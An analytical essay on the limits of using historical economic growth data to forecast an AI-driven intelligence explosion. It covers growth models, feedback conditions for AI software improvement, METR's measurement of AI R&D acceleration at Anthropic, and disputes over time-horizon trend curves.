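An intelligence explosion would be harder to foresee from past growth than the fall in birth rates was. In 1960 a demographer could at least study how births varied with income. Growth after an intelligence explosion would depend largely on how well AI systems do research and how quickly that research improves them. Neither affected the long growth record, because AI systems did almost none of the world's research until the 2020s.

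### Parameters that leave no trace

The semi-endogenous equation that Davidson favours shows the problem. Let N be the number of AI systems doing research, and let m be the amount of research each one does compared with a person. Technology then grows at the rate

growth rate of A = d·(L + m·N)/A^(1−φ)

N was practically zero until recently, so the equation gives the same growth with m = 0.01 as with m = 100 in every year from 10,000 BCE to about 2020. The likelihood of the record is therefore also the same, and a longer or more accurate record wouldn't help to estimate m. It might improve the estimate of φ, which measures how past discoveries affect new ones, but φ could also be different when machines do the research.

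Economists call a related problem the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas. Suppose unemployment falls by half a percentage point for every point that inflation exceeds people's expectations. For decades inflation varies unpredictably around 2%, so people expect 2%, and higher inflation reliably goes with lower unemployment. A government that treats this relation as permanent might hold inflation at 6%, hoping to cut unemployment by two points. But people would soon expect 6%, and unemployment would return to its old level. The relation fitted the data only because expectations had stayed at 2%.

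Lucas wanted economists to build models from things that policy changes don't affect, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Davidson takes a similar approach to growth, looking for the causes behind a curve and asking whether they still operate. But advanced AI would change the available technology, including who or what can do research, so even a model that meets Lucas's standard might fail.

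The econometrician David Hendry, often working with Michael Clements, studied why economic forecasts fail badly. He concluded that the worst failures come from shifts in the average level around which a series moves. Leaving out a variable or estimating a parameter poorly usually does much less damage. For example, suppose growth closes half of the gap to its long-run average each year, and a forecaster has a perfect model of this process. The average then shifts from 2% to 6%, but the forecaster keeps using the old model.

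| Years after the shift | Actual growth | Forecast from the old model | Forecast of no change from last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 3.5% | 5% |
| 4 | 5.75% | 3.75% | 5.5% |
| Long run | 6% | 4% | 6% |

The old model's forecasts are two percentage points too low every year because it keeps predicting a return to the old average. The cruder rule soon adjusts to the new one. Hendry recommended using recent errors to adjust forecasts after a shift, and Davidson does something similar when he restarts Roodman's curve from the actual growth rate, but neither method predicts the shift itself.

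Statistical tests for regime changes also rely on past data. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews methods that search a finished sample for the break dates that minimize total squared error. The forecaster has to set a minimum length for each regime. If it is 15% of the sample, a common choice, these methods can't detect a regime shorter than about 22 years in 150 years of data. A smaller minimum is possible, but at 30% annual growth, output would multiply almost fourteenfold in a decade, and the change would be obvious without a test.

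### Three ways to get from history to a forecast

A single accelerating curve such as Roodman's does not require predicting a shift to faster growth, because the equation already includes the acceleration. It also gives a date for explosive growth, but only on the assumption that the past feedback between output and growth still operates.

Johansen and Sornette interpreted curves of this kind differently, as signs of an abrupt transition to a new regime. In 2001 they fitted accelerating curves to population, output and stock market indices, and dated the transition to the curves' common singularity, at about 2052, give or take ten years. Since real growth can't become infinite, it should start to depart from the curve before then. They noted that population growth had already peaked in about 1970, which they took as evidence that the transition had begun.

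It is sensible to read an impossible prediction of infinite growth as a sign that the growth regime will change, but this gives little guidance about what comes next. An intelligence explosion would count as a new regime, but so would a century of stagnation, and population growth slowed as the supposed singularity approached. The date also depends on the fitted equation, which proponents of this reading accept stops working as the date approaches.

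A base rate from past transitions does not depend on a theory of what caused them. Counting farming and industry as two jumps in about 15.5 doublings of output gave a 31% chance of another jump by 2100. But two events are compatible with a wide range of underlying rates. The standard 95% range for the expected number of events runs from 0.24 to 7.2, which puts the chance of a jump by 2100 anywhere from 4% to 74%, even if jumps do occur at random with the same probability in each doubling. Hanson's growth modes add a guess about how fast the economy might grow in the next era, based on the same few cases.

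The base rate also does not include evidence about AI. A forecaster in 1950 would have calculated much the same chance per doubling as one in 2026, although only the second could see AI systems contributing to research. The base rate is useful as a starting point, before the forecaster considers new developments.

A causal model can take account of AI because the forecaster can change its inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth using models of this type. In one of them, AI can replace workers in every job, so output depends only on technology A and capital K:

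Y = A·K^β

Doubling capital gives β doublings of output directly. It also allows more research, and at the rate that Bloom and colleagues measured for the US economy, each doubling of research effort eventually gives about 0.32 doublings of technology. Growth accelerates if the two effects add up to more than one:

β + 0.32 > 1

The condition for acceleration holds as long as β is above 0.68. If doubling the number of factories and machine workers would double output, β is 1, so shortages of land or energy would have to be fairly severe to prevent acceleration.

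Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated whether growth could exceed 30% without any improvement in technology, just by building more AI workers. They put the computation done by a human brain at 10^15 operations a second, which would take about $15,000 of hardware. If s is the share of output that people save, growth passes 30% when

cost per AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

At $15,000 a worker, people need to save about 20% of output, an ordinary rate. But if matching a person took ten times as much computation, the cost would be $150,000, and people would have to save everything they produced. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much computation it takes to match a person, and no growth record contains that number.

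"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" considers nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. It warns against high confidence, partly because such a forecast applies economic models well outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. Its model can estimate how growth would change once AI replaces workers, but the date of that change has to come from other evidence.

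### The feedback condition

An intelligence explosion could begin inside AI companies long before machines could do every job. In the narrowest version, only software improves. Better algorithms let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, that then find still better algorithms. Whether this process speeds up or dies down depends on how quickly the research gets harder.

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing power, and let R be the amount of research. In a simple model,

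growth rate of S = d·R/S^(1/r)

Here r measures the returns to research. For growth to stay steady, S has to grow r times as fast as R, so each doubling of research input eventually brings r doublings of efficiency. Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling S doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so R rises in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to

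S^(1 − 1/r)

This is the familiar power-law equation, with a scale exponent B of 1 − 1/r. Growth accelerates only if r is above 1, meaning that each doubling of research input more than doubles software efficiency.

Researchers don't know whether r is above 1. In 2024, Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, with wide margins of error. Davidson's later work on AI software uses a central value of about 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table applies the report's time formula to values like these, assuming that software efficiency is doubling once a year when AI takes over the research.

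| Returns to research (r) | Scale exponent (B) | What happens to the growth rate | Time to the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1.5 | Halves in 1 year | None |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | Halves in 6 years | None |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | Doubles in 4 years | 9 years |
| 1.4 | 0.29 | Doubles in 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 3.6 | 0.72 | Doubles in 1 year | 2 years |

As with output, the singularity here has no physical meaning, but plausible values of r allow the same process either to run down within a couple of years or to become extremely fast.

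In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the growing difficulty of research is a strong reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen. He notes that drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Similarly, the capacity of computer chips doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014 only because research effort rose enough to offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity.

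The chip figures show that research can become much harder and still satisfy the feedback condition. Over those 43 years, capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so r was about 5, far above the threshold. But chip companies also need factories, which take years to build, so a high r for chips doesn't imply a fast feedback loop.

AI research needs more than researchers too. People test ideas by running experiments on large numbers of chips, and better software can't freely increase the supply of chips. Suppose researchers and computing power contribute equally to R, so that doubling the researchers alone raises R by only 41%. R then rises with the square root of S, and the scale exponent becomes

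B = 1/2 − 1/r

Now r has to exceed 2 for growth to accelerate. With Davidson's central value of 1.2, growth would slow unless companies kept adding chips. More efficient software may also weaken the constraint by letting experiments run on less computing power, but we can't estimate by how much from the growth record.

### Why fast tasks may not make a fast economy

An explosion in AI software would not automatically become an explosion in GWP, because producing bread, houses and electricity requires more than information. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) argues that the long-run effect depends on how easily information can replace other inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the mix of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by 1%. Unbounded growth is possible only if the elasticity in production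 is above 1, because below 1 the inputs that improve slowly eventually limit growth.

A short calculation shows how much they hold back. Suppose machines take over tasks that account for a share s of spending, and those tasks become free and unlimited. If the elasticity e is below 1 and people don't move to other tasks, output rises by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−e/(1 − e))

| Share of spending on the tasks | e = 0.2 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.8 |
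|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 2 | 16 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 10 | 10,000 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely good software for 2% of the economy raises output by only 2%, but output could rise tenfold if machines took over 90%. The gains depend heavily on both the elasticity and the share, and they would be larger if people moved to the remaining tasks.

Nordhaus looked for signs that the US economy was approaching the conditions for a takeoff. One test used 89 categories of consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. If goods substitute easily for one another, people should spend a growing share of their money on the ones whose prices fall fastest. He generally found that the share shrank, because people bought more of a product as it became cheaper, but not enough more to offset the lower price. In a version published in 2021, five of his seven tests gave evidence against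 an approaching takeoff, and he concluded that it was "not near".

Nordhaus's results explain how the cost of computation could fall by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014 without speeding up the whole economy. They are weaker evidence about AI that can do a person's job. Consumers' willingness to buy cheap electronics instead of food has little to do with an employer's ability to replace an accountant with software, and that ability could change suddenly. Nordhaus thinks productivity would probably accelerate greatly if computers could do everything people can.

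Jones and the economist Christopher Tonetti studied the production side in a model with "weak links", tasks that limit output because others can't easily replace them. They used the history of US automation to set the model's parameters, then let machines gradually take over more of the work of producing both goods and ideas. Growth in the model accelerates slowly. Output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060.

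This is probably the best attempt to forecast AI's effects from economic history, since it uses evidence on automation instead of total output. But past automation replaced people in some tasks and left them the rest. If AI could also take over the weak links, a model based on that history would underestimate the effect. The forecast is more reliable for the years in which people still do many essential tasks than for the period after that.

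### A measured speed-up at Anthropic

Until 2026, outsiders had little direct evidence of how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed figures on benchmarks, computing power and hiring. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

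METR relied partly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused it.

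Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative, since it might help competitors go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

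Employees estimated a much larger speed-up. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, but the gap could also come from tasks that AI speeds up less. If tasks that originally took 55% of a research project's time went 12 times faster, and the rest went no faster, the whole project would go only about twice as fast.

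Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who has modelled this effect, stresses that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. The discussion of his model includes a simple case in which half of a team's time originally goes to work other than coding, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. Even instant coding could then at most double the number of projects the team completes.

METR saw no evidence that shortages of data, ideas or computing power for training and experiments would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident, and had changed its view several times as it got more information. People were still directing the research, and AI mostly assisted them. METR judged in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but it thought those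 models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

A doubled pace of progress shows that AI is contributing substantially to AI research, which was still uncertain a few years ago, but it doesn't show that the feedback condition holds. In the simple model, doubling R immediately doubles the growth rate of S, whatever the value of r. If r is below 1, the extra growth then fades unless companies keep adding research effort from outside the loop. To tell whether r is below 1, METR would need to track the pace over several generations of models and separate the effect of better software from that of more chips and staff.

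The speed-up is also in benchmark scores, not output. Even an explosion in those scores would have to work through the slow parts of the economy before it showed up in GWP.

### The same fitting problem in AI trends

Forecasters who use AI data instead of ten thousand years of gross world product face many of the same difficulties with a much shorter record. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested eight curves on four measures of AI capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, forecast the following six months, then added another observation and repeated the process.

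Three of the four measures showed clear acceleration. The best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, a test in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

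This repeats the dispute between Garfinkel and Christiano on a scale of months. Reasoning models may have caused a single jump to a faster but steady pace, or they may be one stage of a continuing acceleration. Continuing acceleration would imply a much earlier explosion, but a test of predictions six months ahead has little power to distinguish the two possibilities.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is open to the same doubt. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the assessment's chart of benchmark scores. A line with a sudden jump at the arrival of Mythos, a larger family of models, and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards also fitted the points quite well. Starting the faster period ten weeks later raised that multiple to 1.69. These alternatives still imply acceleration, but a one-off jump from a larger model is much weaker evidence about future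 progress than a lasting increase in speed.

Forecasters argue most about a measure called the time horizon. METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in that person's time, that the model completes half of the time. In a 2025 paper, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years.

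Suppose the horizon doubled ten times in six years and is now two hours. An exponential curve with a doubling every 7.2 months would match this, and so would a superexponential curve whose first doubling took 11 months and each later one 10% less time than the one before. The two curves start and end at the same points and never differ by more than a factor of about 2.5 in between, while the horizon rises a thousandfold. With noisy data, a forecaster could easily be unsure which curve was right.

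| Years from now | Exponential curve | Superexponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 | 6 hours | 23 hours |
| 2 | 20 hours | 1,200 hours |
| 3 | 64 hours | 116 million hours |
| 3.2 | 81 hours | Infinite |

The AI Futures Project used a curve like this in the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The blogger titotal objected that the superexponential version of the model largely assumes its conclusion. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, all future doublings together take ten times as long as the next one. With a next doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite in 45 months, whether AI can currently handle tasks of 15 minutes or 15 seconds.

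A reasonable argument supports the shape of the curve, though not the 10%. An AI system that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon even though its ability was finite. So if AI ever reaches that level, the horizon has to accelerate at some point. But this follows from how METR defines the measure and doesn't show that the acceleration has begun or how fast it will be.

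Early results seemed to count against the model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR measured its 50% horizon, the length of task it could complete half the time, at 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. A commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called the shorter figure strong evidence against the superexponential curve, which required four hours by the end of the year. But the horizon was growing faster than before. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer record.

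By November 2026 opinion had moved the other way. The blogger thezvi took METR's findings at Anthropic to mean that progress was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. He wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, by a naive extrapolation, recursive self-improvement (RSI) could be less than a year away. He also noted that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. Within about eighteen months, experienced forecasters had therefore overestimated one measure of progress and underestimated another.

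The change doesn't show that the original curve was right, because a forecast can come close to the right date for the wrong reason, and the evidence from Anthropic concerns a different measure. Measuring the time horizon is also becoming difficult, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

Results from ordinary work are less dramatic than benchmark results. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The length of real tasks that AI could handle with 80% reliability at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's chart implied. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including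 the two with the highest benchmark scores, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

Naam's comparison is a useful corrective because benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark, and real work is often less clearly defined. But staff choose which tasks to give AI and may be slow to hand over longer ones, so the data can understate what the models can do. The two kinds of measure may differ widely for some time. Research on AI software contains many tasks with clear scores, so it could speed up sharply while most other work changes slowly.

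### How much the long record can add

Thorstad argues that the prediction of an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. He notes that in one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. Many trends accelerate for a while and then flatten, so he thinks defenders of such a model need strong reasons to expect the acceleration to last.

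The growth rate of GWP has already risen tenfold twice, so a third such rise, to 30%, would be a huge change but would have precedent. How much this precedent matters depends on the forecaster's other evidence. Suppose recent AI progress is ten times as likely if growth will jump by 2100 as if it won't. A forecaster who started with a 31% chance of a jump, based on the number of past jumps per doubling of GWP, would move to 82%. One who started with 1.3%, based on the number per year, would move to only 12%.

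The reply supports explosive economic growth better than it supports Bostrom's model. Recorded output has never risen by anything close to a thousandfold in eighteen months. Population and output also grew through births, harvests and investment, which have no close counterpart in how software improves. A precedent for faster growth is therefore only weak evidence for a particular kind of explosion in AI.

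History is even less useful for predicting the timing. The two forecasters in the example could agree on every figure since 10,000 BCE but disagree about whether r is 0.8 or 1.4, which determines whether the software loop slows down or speeds up. They could also disagree about when AI systems will be able to run experiments without people, or how many chips those experiments will need. Measurements of AI research over several generations of models might settle these disagreements, but better estimates of medieval population would not.
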